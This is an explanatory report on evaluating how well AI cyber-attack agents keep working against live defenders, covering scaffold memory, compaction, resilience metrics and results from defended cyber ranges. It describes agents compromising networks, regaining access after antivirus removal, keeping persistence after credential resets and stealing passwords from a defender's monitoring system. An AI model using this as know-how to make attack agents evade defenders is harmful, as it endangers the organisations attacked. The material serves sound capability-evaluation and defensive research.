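# How Memory and Context Design Affect the Measured Resilience of AI Attack Agents

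## Attack agents, scaffolds and active defenders

An attack agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and tries to break into a test network. Government institutes, AI companies and academic groups run these agents to find out how much of a real intrusion a model could carry out without human guidance. In most of these tests, the network has no active defender. Some evaluators now add one, which can be a person, a script or a second AI agent that detects the attack and responds while it is under way. They then measure the attack agent's resilience, which is the share of its undefended performance that it keeps when a defender is present.

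An attack agent's measured resilience depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. A weak scaffold can make a capable model look brittle, so an assessor who sees an agent fail against a defender has to work out whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. It counts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one call. To make an agent, a programmer writes a loop around the model. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, describe the cycle as an action, an observation, an update of the agent's state and the choice of the next action. One turn goes roughly like this:

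1. The scaffold assembles the context: the instructions, the task, a list of tools and a record of the run so far.
2. The model reads the context and returns some reasoning and a request to use a tool, for example to check which machines on a network respond.
3. The scaffold parses the request, runs the tool and captures the output.
4. The scaffold adds the request and the output to the record, and the next turn starts.

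The record grows with every turn. An intrusion can take hours and a single tool can return pages of text, so on a long run the record eventually outgrows the context window. In the agents that Bouchari and colleagues built, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise its earlier findings when the record becomes too long, a step known as compaction.

Between turns the model retains nothing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this in a short piece of notation. Let $s_t$ be the state of the run at step $t$, comprising the full context and any stored memory. The scaffold applies a function $c$ that selects what to show the model, and the model, with weights $\theta$, draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends only on that selection:

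$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

The tool then returns an observation $o_t$, and the scaffold builds $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$. The model receives information about the run only through $c$. If a tool returned a password at step 12 and the selection at step 60 leaves it out, the model cannot use the password at that step.

### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

*SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as every fixed part of the agent other than the model's weights, including the standing instructions, the code that routes tool requests and the code that extracts an answer. Many authors call this the "harness", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) documents how loosely the field uses both words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold"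 as synonyms, but reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate software that launches and grades the tests.

Zhang and colleagues describe building the context, running tools, parsing, retrying, summarising and stopping as scaffold decisions. The model's remaining job is to interpret the text it receives and choose what to do next.

The division between model and scaffold is less clean than this suggests. A scaffold may determine when a summary happens and how long it can be, but the model usually writes it, so either can cause a bad summary. Zhang and colleagues also assign adaptation and error recovery to the scaffold and not to the model, which their notation doesn't require. When two models receive the same clear error message in the same scaffold, one may try another route while the other repeats itself. Bouchari and colleagues' simplest agent solved 9 of 30 security puzzles with GPT-4.1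 and 19 with GPT-5. Changing the scaffold can matter a great deal too. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another.

Four scaffold functions most directly affect how an agent copes with a defender. The first is summarising history, which determines what is kept from the early part of a run. The second is storing state. Many scaffolds record findings outside the context window, in a state store, and read them back when needed. The third is replanning, which means revising the intended steps after a failure or a new finding. A scaffold can leave this to the model turn by turn or force it with a separate planning stage. The fourth is returning tool output, because the scaffold controls how much of a tool's result or error reaches the model.

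A more elaborate scaffold does not guarantee a better attack agent. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source attack frameworks and two baselines on a common set of challenges, and had more than 15 researchers read over 1,500 logs. They name memory management as a key factor in performance. Yet the two baselines, general-purpose coding agents with minimal instructions, outscored most of the specialised frameworks. An assessor who uses an elaborate attack scaffold may therefore still measure performance well below the model's best.

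### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

The puzzles in these studies are capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs. The evaluator hides a short string, the flag, behind a security weakness, and the agent succeeds if it returns the string. CTFs are safe, easy to repeat and nearly trivial to score, but they are becoming too easy for agents. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) revisited challenges that human participants had struggled with even with help from 2025 chatbots. A coding agent running Claude models from early 2026 solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

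A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent has to complete a long sequence of steps. In the ranges of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), experts have arranged hosts, services and vulnerabilities into attack chains that start from the point of first access. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used two ranges, a corporate network with a 32-step attack and an industrial control system with a 7-step attack.

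AISI says that these ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. An agent in such a range can fail the same login a hundred times and lose only time and tokens. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success in every completed run on a harder range, a network with stronger security controls. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that relevant assessments will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

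Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, distinguish static ranges, where the network changes only in response to the attacker's actions, from dynamic ranges, where other agents change it independently. They ran the same attack agent in the same range under both conditions, undefended and defended. The defender was a language-model agent with the network's documentation, administrative credentials and access to the monitoring systems. On a 6-machine network, the attack agent captured all 6 flags when undefended and none against a single defender with control of every machine. On a 30-machine network, the count fell from 20 flags to none.

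### What a defender changes

The defender in that study could choose among five kinds of response. They look quite different from the attack agent's side.

| Defender's response | What changes in the network | What the attack agent is likely to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a connection | A route that carried traffic stops carrying it | A refusal or a long silence, much like an ordinary network fault |
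| Ending a process | A program the agent relied on stops running | A dropped session, often with no reason given |
| Changing credentials | A password or key stops working | A failed login, which may look the same as a typing error |
| Isolating a machine | The machine leaves the network, along with anything reachable only through it | Several routes that fail at once |
| Planting a decoy | A false machine, account or service appears | An apparent success, with the cost arriving later as wasted steps or an alert |

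The agent isn't told about the defender's changes. It has to infer them from failures, most of which could also have innocent explanations. After a password change, the agent's notes still list the old password as working. This entry is a stale fact, meaning that it was true when the agent recorded it but is now false. A decoy instead leads the agent to add a note that was never true, while its older notes remain correct.

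Timing matters as much as the kind of response. In the 30-machine test, the defenders that held the attacker to zero had set the firewalls to refuse traffic by default before the attacker could establish itself, which made every server unreachable. Because the attack agent had no position to lose, this result is good evidence about the defence but rather poor evidence about whether the agent could have recovered from a setback halfway through. In another run on the same network, a lone defender applied its firewall rules in the wrong order and locked both itself and the attacker out of the web server it was protecting.

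### One stalled run with four possible causes

Suppose an attack agent in a defended range finds two accounts early on, an administrator's and one with fewer privileges, and uses the administrator's account to reach a file server. At turn 41 the defender changes the administrator's password, and the agent's next login fails. The agent tries the same password twice more and rescans some machines it has already scanned, but the run ends before it reaches the objective. The score sheet would list a success without the defender and a failure with one.

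Poor reasoning could explain the retries. Perhaps the model kept retrying even though its context contained a clear rejection message and the details of the second account.

An agent may also fail because its memory omitted something it later needed. Suppose a summary at turn 30 kept the administrator's password but dropped the other account, which looked unimportant at the time. At turn 41, the agent would have no other account to try.

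The error may have been uninformative. If the scaffold returned only "command failed" for both this error and a timeout, retrying was sensible.

Alternatively, the agent may have already turned to the second account when it reached its token budget (the total number of tokens it is allowed to use in one run) and the scaffold stopped it.

Only the first is clearly a weakness of the model. The second and third are mainly faults of the scaffold, though the model is partly responsible if it wrote the summary. The fourth depends on how much a real attacker would be willing to spend. These problems can also occur together, and a vague error does more harm to an agent that has lost its alternatives.

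*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem outside security. Its experiments varied how much work the scaffold did. Differences between models disappeared when the scaffold did all the critical steps. When the model did everything, the weakest models' scores combined wrong decisions with mechanical failures to write out the results. Separating the two required an intermediate setting where the scaffold handled the mechanical work and the model chose only whether to retry or skip after a fault.

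Dropped connections and hung tools also affect results in real intrusion tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times as a single agent on a 15-machine practice network with 27 flags. Eight runs ended with one flag or none because connections dropped or tools hung. The best run took 8 flags, but the average was at most 2.4, and it is unclear which number describes the model. The cause of the failures was fairly easy to find because no defender was present. With a defender, a dropped connection could also be the result of a new firewall rule.

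The test team's small habits also affect the result. In the same study, the attack agent sometimes paused during long sessions to wait for instructions, and the operator replied with the single word "continue". A scaffold that treated a pause as the end of the run would have made the agent look weaker. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model scores zero across many trials, the task is usually broken, rather than the agent incapable. This advice is less useful when a defender is involved, because a good defence also produces scores of zero.

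### Why an assessor needs to know

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training to measure them at a level relevant to the test's purpose. The methods include giving the model better instructions, access to tools or a better scaffold, and choosing the best of several attempts. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that such techniques can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

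The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the same model could do under the best elicitation a realistic actor could supply. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example similar to the stalled run. A scaffold that preserves state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler scaffold. OpenAI treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure because the score then does not measure the capability the evaluator is reporting on.

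Release decisions depend on these scores. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other criteria, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. SecurityWeek reported that a model with this rating requires additional safeguards before release. People often monitor hardened systems, so an agent that fails when a defender responds seems reassuring.

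How an outsider could fix an attack agent's poor performance against active defenders depends on the cause. If the model reasons badly after a setback, an outsider would have to retrain it or compensate in some other way, which may be difficult. If the scaffold lost a note or hid an error message, an outsider can fix the fault in ordinary software after the model's release, without changing the weights. The same defended score would therefore support quite different decisions in these two cases.

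The International Network warns that assessors can also overestimate a model's capability if their elicitation overfits to the test. AISI adds that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford. If a specialist team spent months tuning a scaffold, the results may be good evidence of what a well-funded group could do with the same model but little evidence of what a lone novice could do.

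## How resilience to defender response is measured

An evaluator who has run an attack agent with and without a defender can compare how far the agent got, how long it took, or what it did after each of the defender's actions. These comparisons can lead to quite different conclusions about resilience for the same pair of runs.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of success retained. If $S_u$ is the agent's average score when undefended and $S_d$ is its average score when defended, then

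$$\text{share retained} = \frac{S_d}{S_u}$$

An agent that takes over 10 machines without a defender and 4 with one retains 40% of its undefended score. Dividing by the undefended score matters because most agents miss some targets even without a defender. The retained share is undefined when $S_u$ is zero and varies widely when $S_u$ is small. It also depends on what the evaluator counts. If a defended agent reaches half as many machines but still steals the one file it was sent for, it retains 50% when the evaluator counts machines and 100% when the evaluator counts stolen files.

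*ATOBench* (2026), which tests how penetration-testing agents handle misleading evidence from their targets, uses a stricter main measure of resilience. It includes only matched pairs of runs in which the agent showed the relevant ability in the unaltered condition and reached the target in the deceptive one. This removes many failures unrelated to the deception, but it can also exaggerate the deception's effect. Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time whether or not a defender is present. Among the pairs where the undefended run succeeded, the defended run succeeds only 60% of the time, so a defender that has no effect appears to have reduced the agent's ability by 40%. A second undefended run of each task would reveal the error because it would show the same drop.

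Slowdown is the time the agent needs to reach a milestone with a defender present, divided by the time it needs without one. Some defended runs never reach the milestone, so they have no time to compare. If the evaluator leaves them out, only the quicker runs remain and the defender looks weaker than it was. Clock time also includes delays from hung tools and slow responses from the model's provider, so it's worth counting turns and tokens as well.

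The recovery rate is the share of defender interventions after which the agent makes new progress within a fixed allowance. For $n$ interventions and an allowance of $K$ turns,

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{new milestone within } K \text{ turns of intervention } i\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the agent reaches a new milestone in time and 0 if it doesn't. This is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by adapting, and the hardest to collect. The evaluator needs a timed log of the defender's actions and a list of milestones fixed in advance. An agent may also reach a milestone simply by carrying on with work that the defender never touched, so the rate needs a baseline: how often an undefended agent makes progress in a window of the same length. Agents that get deeper into a network probably face more interventions and harder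 ones. An agent that never gets in may face none, in which case it has no recovery rate at all.

A final score also hides when things happened. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, address this from the defender's side with a score they recalculate at every event during an attack:

$$R(t) = P(t)\cdot M(t)\cdot\left(1 - 0.2\,D(t)\right)$$

$P$ falls as the attacker gains access, and it falls further when that access carries high privileges or is close to a critical asset. With a privilege weight of 1, a single foothold beside industrial equipment (closeness 0.9) cuts $P$ from 1 to 0.18, while one on a peripheral workstation (closeness 0.1) cuts it to 0.67. $M$ falls as the attacker damages critical assets, and $D$ rises when the defender isolates or restarts machines where the attacker isn't present. Boboila and colleagues average $R$ over the whole attack to get a number between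 0 and 1, which they compare with a run that has no defender.

In their paper, "resilience" means the network's resilience, so a high score means the attacker did poorly. Their attacker is a scripted program with a fixed order of fallbacks, so the results are of little use for understanding how a language model adapts. But an assessor could average an attack agent's progress over time in the same way, to distinguish an agent that stalled at once from one that stalled in the last ten minutes.

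### Paired runs on four networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the undefended and defended conditions on four networks. Two were the 6-machine and 30-machine networks from the previous section, which are part of the open-source platform MHBench. Sessions on these lasted 60 minutes, and the attack agent scored by capturing flags. The other two came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies exercises to governments and armed forces. One modelled a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the score was the number of machines under the attacker's full administrative control, and sessions had no time limit.

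The attacker in every defended run was Claude Opus 4.6, using the same scaffold. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.5 and alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on a customer's own hardware, but found that only Opus 4.6 could sustain a long intrusion. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, and both used the same system prompt.

The MHBench tests used three defender setups: one defender on a single machine, a separate defender on every machine, or one defender in control of the whole network. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

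The last column below divides each defended result by the undefended one.

| Network | Defender | Undefended result | Defended result | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | On one web server | 6 flags | 4 flags | 67% |
| 6 machines | Covering every machine | 6 flags | 0 flags | 0% |
| 30 machines | On one web server | 20 flags | 18 flags | 90% |
| 30 machines | On one database server | 20 flags | 20 flags | 100% |
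| 30 machines | On one employee's machine | 20 flags | 21 flags (Opus 4.6) or 20 (alias2-mini) | 105% or 100% |
| 30 machines | Covering every machine | 20 flags | 0 flags | 0% |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines in 4h11m | 6 machines in 12h09m | 55% |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4h11m | 11 machines in 4h45m | 100% |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48h | 0 machines in 6h53m | 0% |
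| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48h | 0 machines in 4h39m | 0% |

The paper's text describes the 30-machine result as a fall from 100% to 0%, but its results table shows that the undefended agent captured only 20 of the 30 flags. The agent never found the route to the part of the network with the other ten.

The same table credits each defender with the percentage of all 30 flags that the attacker failed to capture. The defender on the database server therefore scores 33%, although the attacker captured the same number of flags as it did with no defender. Opus 4.6 on the employee's machine scores 30%, although the attacker captured one more than with no defender.

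According to the abstract, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55%. That range excludes the single-machine defences and the weaker defender's result at the technology company, where attacker success did not fall.

### How much of the slowdown was the defender's doing

The technology company is the most interesting case because the attacker made progress there against a live defender. With the defender active, compromised machines fell from 11 to 6, and the time taken rose from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, a 2.9-fold slowdown.

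Both numbers are less reliable than they appear. The undefended result comes from the better of two sessions. In the other, the agent took over 6 machines in 5 hours 4 minutes, and the researchers attribute the lower count to crashed workstations. Compared with that session, the defended agent retained 100% of the undefended result. Retention is also 100% if the objective is to control the company's central account system, which the agent did with and without the defender.

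The two times also refer to different milestones, taking 11 machines and taking 6. Elsewhere in the paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put the takeover of the defended company's accounts at about four and a half hours, so a slowdown based on that event would probably be much smaller than 2.9. The scaffold may also have contributed, because its summaries tended to lose findings in sessions longer than eight hours.

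The 30-machine network gives a rough check on how noisy these timings are. When alias2-mini defended the database server, which the attacker never reached, the attacker took 51 minutes to capture its first flag, compared with 22 minutes with no defender. This 2.3-fold slowdown most likely reflects ordinary variation between runs. With Opus 4.6 defending the same server, the first flag took 26 minutes. If single runs vary this much, a 2.9-fold slowdown from one pair of runs is weak evidence.

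### Prevention and adaptation

The results on the two MHBench networks mostly measure prevention. Defenders that covered every machine finished their initial hardening in 3 to 15 minutes. With no defender, the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag on the small network and 22 minutes on the large one. The defenders had therefore closed the routes the attacker needed before it would normally have succeeded.

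An extra condition would separate prevention from adaptation. The evaluator lets the defender harden the range, switches the defender off and then runs the attack. If $S_h$ is the agent's score on this hardened but unattended network, the share retained splits into two factors:

$$\frac{S_d}{S_u} = \frac{S_h}{S_u}\times\frac{S_d}{S_h}$$

The first factor is the effect of hardening, and the second is the effect of the live response. Suppose an agent scores 10 undefended, 4 on the hardened network and 3 against a live defender. It retains 30% of its undefended score, but 75% of its score on the hardened network. Only the second factor concerns adaptation. If hardening alone reduces the score to zero, that factor is undefined and the test provides no information about adaptation.

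Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not run this condition, but parts of their runs involve a live response. On the two-organisation range, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker 32 minutes after its first scan and took another 16 minutes to block its address on two firewalls and three mail servers. The attack agent spent the next six hours trying other ways in and took no machines. Its recovery rate was therefore 0 out of 1, or 0 out of 5 if each blocked device counts as an intervention. This is evidence of a failure to adapt, although the agent held no machines when the block arrived and so had very few means of adapting.

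At the technology company, the defender changed every domain password but left its own monitoring system poorly secured. The attack agent recovered a new administrator password from that system and continued its attack. This was the most impressive thing the attacker did in the defended runs, but it may not have been adaptation. The researchers describe the password changes as proactive, so the agent may never have relied on the old passwords.

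The MHBench defenders had instructions to keep services running, but their blanket firewall rules on the 30-machine network did not do so. The results table has columns for flags, time and money but none for whether the services still worked. Few companies could defend themselves by cutting off all their servers, so an assessor shouldn't treat that zero as the result an attacker would get in practice. The term $D$ in Boboila and colleagues' score is meant to penalise this sort of defence.

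### A zero without an effective defender

On the two-organisation range, the attack agent compromised 16 machines without defenders and none with them. The range was meant to have 15 machines, and the sixteenth belonged to the simulated adversary's own infrastructure. Reaching the undefended total took about 48 hours, over five sessions according to the text, although the session table lists only four, totalling 47 hours 57 minutes. The defended runs lasted less than 7 hours, and the researchers ended them when the attacker stopped making progress.

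The separate sessions allow a fairer comparison. The agent took 3 machines, all firewalls, in its first undefended session of 4 hours 10 minutes. It took 8 in a session of 11 hours 24 minutes, and took all of them only in the last session, which lasted over 22 hours. The defended run against alias2-mini lasted 4 hours 39 minutes, so it is best compared with the first session. Between those two, the number of machines taken fell from 3 to 0.

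The defender may have caused little of even this smaller fall. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the target firewalls. It also watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the zero mainly to strong passwords and login limits already in place on the range. But those protections were presumably there in the undefended sessions too, and the agent got past some of them in about the same time.

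The run with the misdirected defender therefore works as an accidental control, showing that the attacker could score zero on this range without effective opposition. The Opus 4.6 defender responded far more competently and may well have stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker's score of zero in that run can't establish that.

### Twenty more runs on the same ranges

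Most of the results so far come from single runs, but a largely overlapping team later used the technology company and the two-organisation range again. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups. Each imitation faced each of the two defender models once on each range, for 20 runs in total. The defenders again had a 30-minute head start, and the attackers then had about five and a half hours.

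| Range | Defender | Machines taken in each of five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6, 3, 4, 2, 8 | 4.6 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 12, 6, 11, 10, 10 | 9.8 |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.4 |

The study has no undefended runs of its own, so the only baselines are the earlier undefended sessions at the technology company, which ended with 6 and 11 machines. The average of 4.6 against Opus 4.6 is below both, which makes it more believable that a strong defender holds the attacker back on that range. The average of 9.8 against alias2-mini is between them, so there is no sign that the weaker defender had any effect. The comparison is loose because the later attackers had different instructions and a newer version of the scaffold.

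The spread of results is as informative as the averages. With the same attacker and defender models, the attacker took over between 2 and 8 machines. Differences between the imitated groups may explain some of that variation, but one run per group is too few to separate their effect from chance.

Balassone and colleagues report that all ten runs at the technology company ended in compromise, while all ten on the two-organisation range ended in a defence or a stalemate. This split depends partly on how the researchers labelled the runs. In one run at the technology company, the attacker took two firewalls and got no further, and the researchers recorded a win for the attacker. In one run on the two-organisation range, the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended, and the researchers recorded a defence. A binary outcome would hide the fact that both attackers took the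 same number of machines.

They also argue that longer sessions would not have changed any outcome, because the agents had already settled into repetitive loops. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier undefended results on the same two-organisation range, where the agent needed a session of more than 22 hours to take everything.

How quickly the defender noticed the attack was a poor predictor of the result. At the technology company, the fastest detection, at 8 minutes, came in the run where the attacker took all 12 machines. Changing the factory passwords on security tools before the attack mattered far more, according to Balassone and colleagues, so prevention again had the largest measured effect.

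### Scores of zero

A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that agents of different ability all score zero. This can hide what a scaffold contributes. Suppose one scaffold lets an agent recover from 10% of a defender's interventions and a better one lets it recover from 50%. If the defender shuts the agent out before it gains any access, both scaffolds score zero despite this difference. A zero from one run is also weak evidence, because a single failure on a yes-or-no objective is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 95%.

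On the MHBench networks, scores under defense were near one extreme or the other. The attacker scored zero against full defender coverage, but kept at least 90% of its flags when only one machine of the 30-machine network had a defender. The technology company with an Opus 4.6 defender is more useful for comparing scaffolds, because scores there ranged from 2 to 8 and could either rise or fall.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI systems the same prompts and the same budget of 500 steps and two hours, and ran each system three times on eight ranges. Of the 156 machines, 113 were decoys or supporting services outside the attack path. Some ranges included antivirus software, machines that restarted periodically, or a simulated defender that reacted to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

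The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved an average of 31.7% of the tasks that follow an initial break-in. The other five systems averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%. Results varied a lot between runs. Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded raised the best system's score to 43.9%.

When antivirus software removed a malicious file, the agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, which are decoy services meant to attract and expose intruders. A score based only on the number of machines taken would include the recoveries but not the honeypot alerts.

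Liu and colleagues do not report results for the defended ranges with the defences switched off, so readers can't calculate what share of its undefended score an agent kept. An agent that scored 31.7% may have lost a lot to the defences or almost nothing. The effects of the model and the scaffold are also hard to separate, because most of the systems pair a model with its own company's scaffold. Three models did run in the same scaffold, Claude Code, and their average scores ranged from 11.4% to 15.0%. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, refused to continue in 12 trials, which the researchers excluded from its average.

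*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that already had limited access to a machine could make that access last. It compared success on 128 tasks with and without built-in security controls, such as signature checks and restrictions on what software can run. With the controls on, the five agents succeeded in 5.5% to 13.3% of tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. These scores are low but above zero, so a better scaffold could still make a visible difference.

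The paper calls these controls "active defense", but they are fixed rules that don't respond to the attacker, so for an assessor they count as hardening.

Its scoring method is more relevant to recovery. Chen and colleagues award six levels of credit in order. The first three cover setting up lasting access and getting it to work. The last three cover whether that access survives after the evaluator revokes the original credentials, restarts services and finally reboots or rebuilds the machine. On the main set of 203 tasks, which had no added controls, GPT-5.6-sol passed the first level in 74.9% of tasks, the third in 48.3% and the sixth in 44.8%. Most of its failures came while it was setting up access, and few came from the disruptions.

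The levels show more than a pass/fail score, which would have given only the final figure. However, the evaluator disrupts the machine after the agent has finished, so the last three levels measure how durable the agent's work was, not whether the agent would notice a disruption and change its plan.

### The defender's skill is part of the score

Sperisen and colleagues want active defenders in assessments because passive tests are getting easier and because AI may be helping defenders as well as attackers. A test with no defender does not measure the help defenders get. A model that looks alarming on an undefended range could be less alarming against an organisation that uses AI to protect itself.

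The runs at the technology company support the warning about the defenders' skill. Replacing Opus 4.6 with alias2-mini as the defender roughly doubled the average number of machines the attacker took, from 4.6 to 9.8, with no change to the attacker's model or scaffold. A resilience score therefore describes an attacker and a defender together. An assessor who reports that an agent "retains 40%" should also report which defender it faced, what access that defender had and how long it had to prepare.

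Defenders can also look better than they are because the attacking agents set off so many alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their agent to be stealthy, but it still triggered thousands of alerts, and they conclude that their tests probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks. An agent that triggered fewer alerts might retain more of its performance against the same defender.

Sperisen and colleagues saw an AI model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target system, which saved it time and money. This affects any paired test, because if an evaluator runs the undefended condition first and doesn't fully reset the range, the agent in the defended condition may inherit a way in and appear more resilient than it is.

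## Memory summaries and what they lose

A defender who slows an attack makes the run longer, so the scaffold is more likely to have to shorten the record. If the scaffold discards something the agent needs after a setback, the defended score falls, and the drop has little to do with the model's reasoning.

### How compaction works

The scaffold tracks the size of the record and starts a compaction when the remaining space falls below a threshold. *CompactionRL* (2026), which trains models to work across compactions, uses this kind of trigger, while other scaffolds base the trigger on the number of turns. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems compact well before the window is full because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information.

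The scaffold then gives a model the older part of the record and an instruction to summarise it. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 of these instructions from widely used agent systems. Developers ask for the decisions made so far in 18 of them and for the remaining work in 17, so the summary often includes a plan as well as a record of past work.

Finally, the scaffold replaces the old history with the summary. Let $P$ be the fixed instructions and the task, $H_t$ the history since the last compaction, and $R_t$ the most recent exchange. In a slightly simplified version of Min and Chen's notation, the summariser $\mathcal{C}$ produces a new summary $M_t$, and the agent continues from the joined text on the right:

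$$M_t = \mathcal{C}(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t), \qquad \text{new context} = P \oplus M_t \oplus R_t$$

The instructions and the latest exchange remain word for word, but $H_t$ is gone. Each later summary covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since, as *RECAP* (2026) also describes. If one summary omits a password, every later summary omits it too, unless the agent finds the password again or the scaffold kept a copy in a state store.

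In the stalled run described earlier, dropping the second account from the summary was reasonable at the time, because the account only became valuable once the defender changed the administrator's password. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues more generally that a summary reflects what the summarising model judged important at that moment, and that the agent cannot detect an omission from the shortened context.

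These omissions probably hurt the agent more when a defender is present. In an undefended range, a route that worked once usually keeps working, so forgetting the alternatives matters little. When a defender tries to close that route, the agent needs the details that had looked redundant. This is an inference from how defenders respond, not a measured result.

### How much a summary loses

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the loss from summarising on 200 tasks in web research, software repair and office work. They kept only tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They then stopped a successful run partway through, had a model summarise the history to about 10% of its length, and let the agent continue with no more steps than the original run had used. Success fell to 56.7% on average across twelve summarising models.

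Compaction probably caused only part of the 43-point drop, because some continuations would have failed even with the full history. An agent that solved a task three times can still fail on the fourth attempt, and the step limit left no room for a slightly slower route.

The comparison between summarising models is more reliable because only the summariser changed. Success ranged from 46.0% with the weakest summariser to 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. A better model could therefore improve the memory of an attack agent that writes its own summaries, with no change to the scaffold.

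The loss also depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In software repair, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A repair agent's progress is mostly in the files it has edited, which compaction doesn't change. Agents that continued from the edited files at the three-quarter point, with no history or summary, succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% for agents that started again from the original files with the same number of steps.

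An attack run has both kinds of progress. Access the agent has gained remains in the network, like an edited file, but scan results and failed attempts may exist only in the record. A defender who ends sessions and changes passwords removes that access, which leaves the agent more dependent on its summary.

Chen and colleagues also examined how failed runs went wrong. When a summary had omitted something critical, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work than in other failures. Summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled were more common in runs that ended early than in runs that used up their steps. An assessor could see the first pattern as poor adaptation and the second as giving up.

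Min and Chen found that summaries also add information. They checked 26,881 summary entries against what the tools had returned. Only 3.4% of the entries recording exact identifiers lacked a source, but 67.7% of the to-do items did. Both figures are upper limits, because the automated judge tended to mark entries as unsupported. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had.

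In 29 of the 35 failed runs analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because summaries contain to-do lists, so many successful actions presumably carry out an entry too. Unsupported entries were also correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%). A better test was to delete the unsupported entries and rerun the tasks. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the deletions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average success from 76.8% to 82.1%.

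Summaries of the same history also differ. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise histories of various lengths. The summary was 48% as long as the original for a history of about 2,000 tokens, but only 3% as long for one of about 98,000. Asking for a "very detailed" summary made little difference.

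They also repeated each compaction ten times on identical input and scored how similar the summaries were in meaning, with 1 being identical. The average was between 0.65 and 0.83 for histories of 4,000 tokens and between 0.47 and 0.62 for histories of 96,000. The models were fairly small, so frontier models may well be more consistent. Still, two defended runs with the same attacker and defender could turn out differently only because one summary kept a password and the other didn't.

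### Truncation and masking

A scaffold can shorten the record without summarizing it. Truncation deletes the oldest turns. Masking keeps the agent's reasoning and actions from every turn but replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder.

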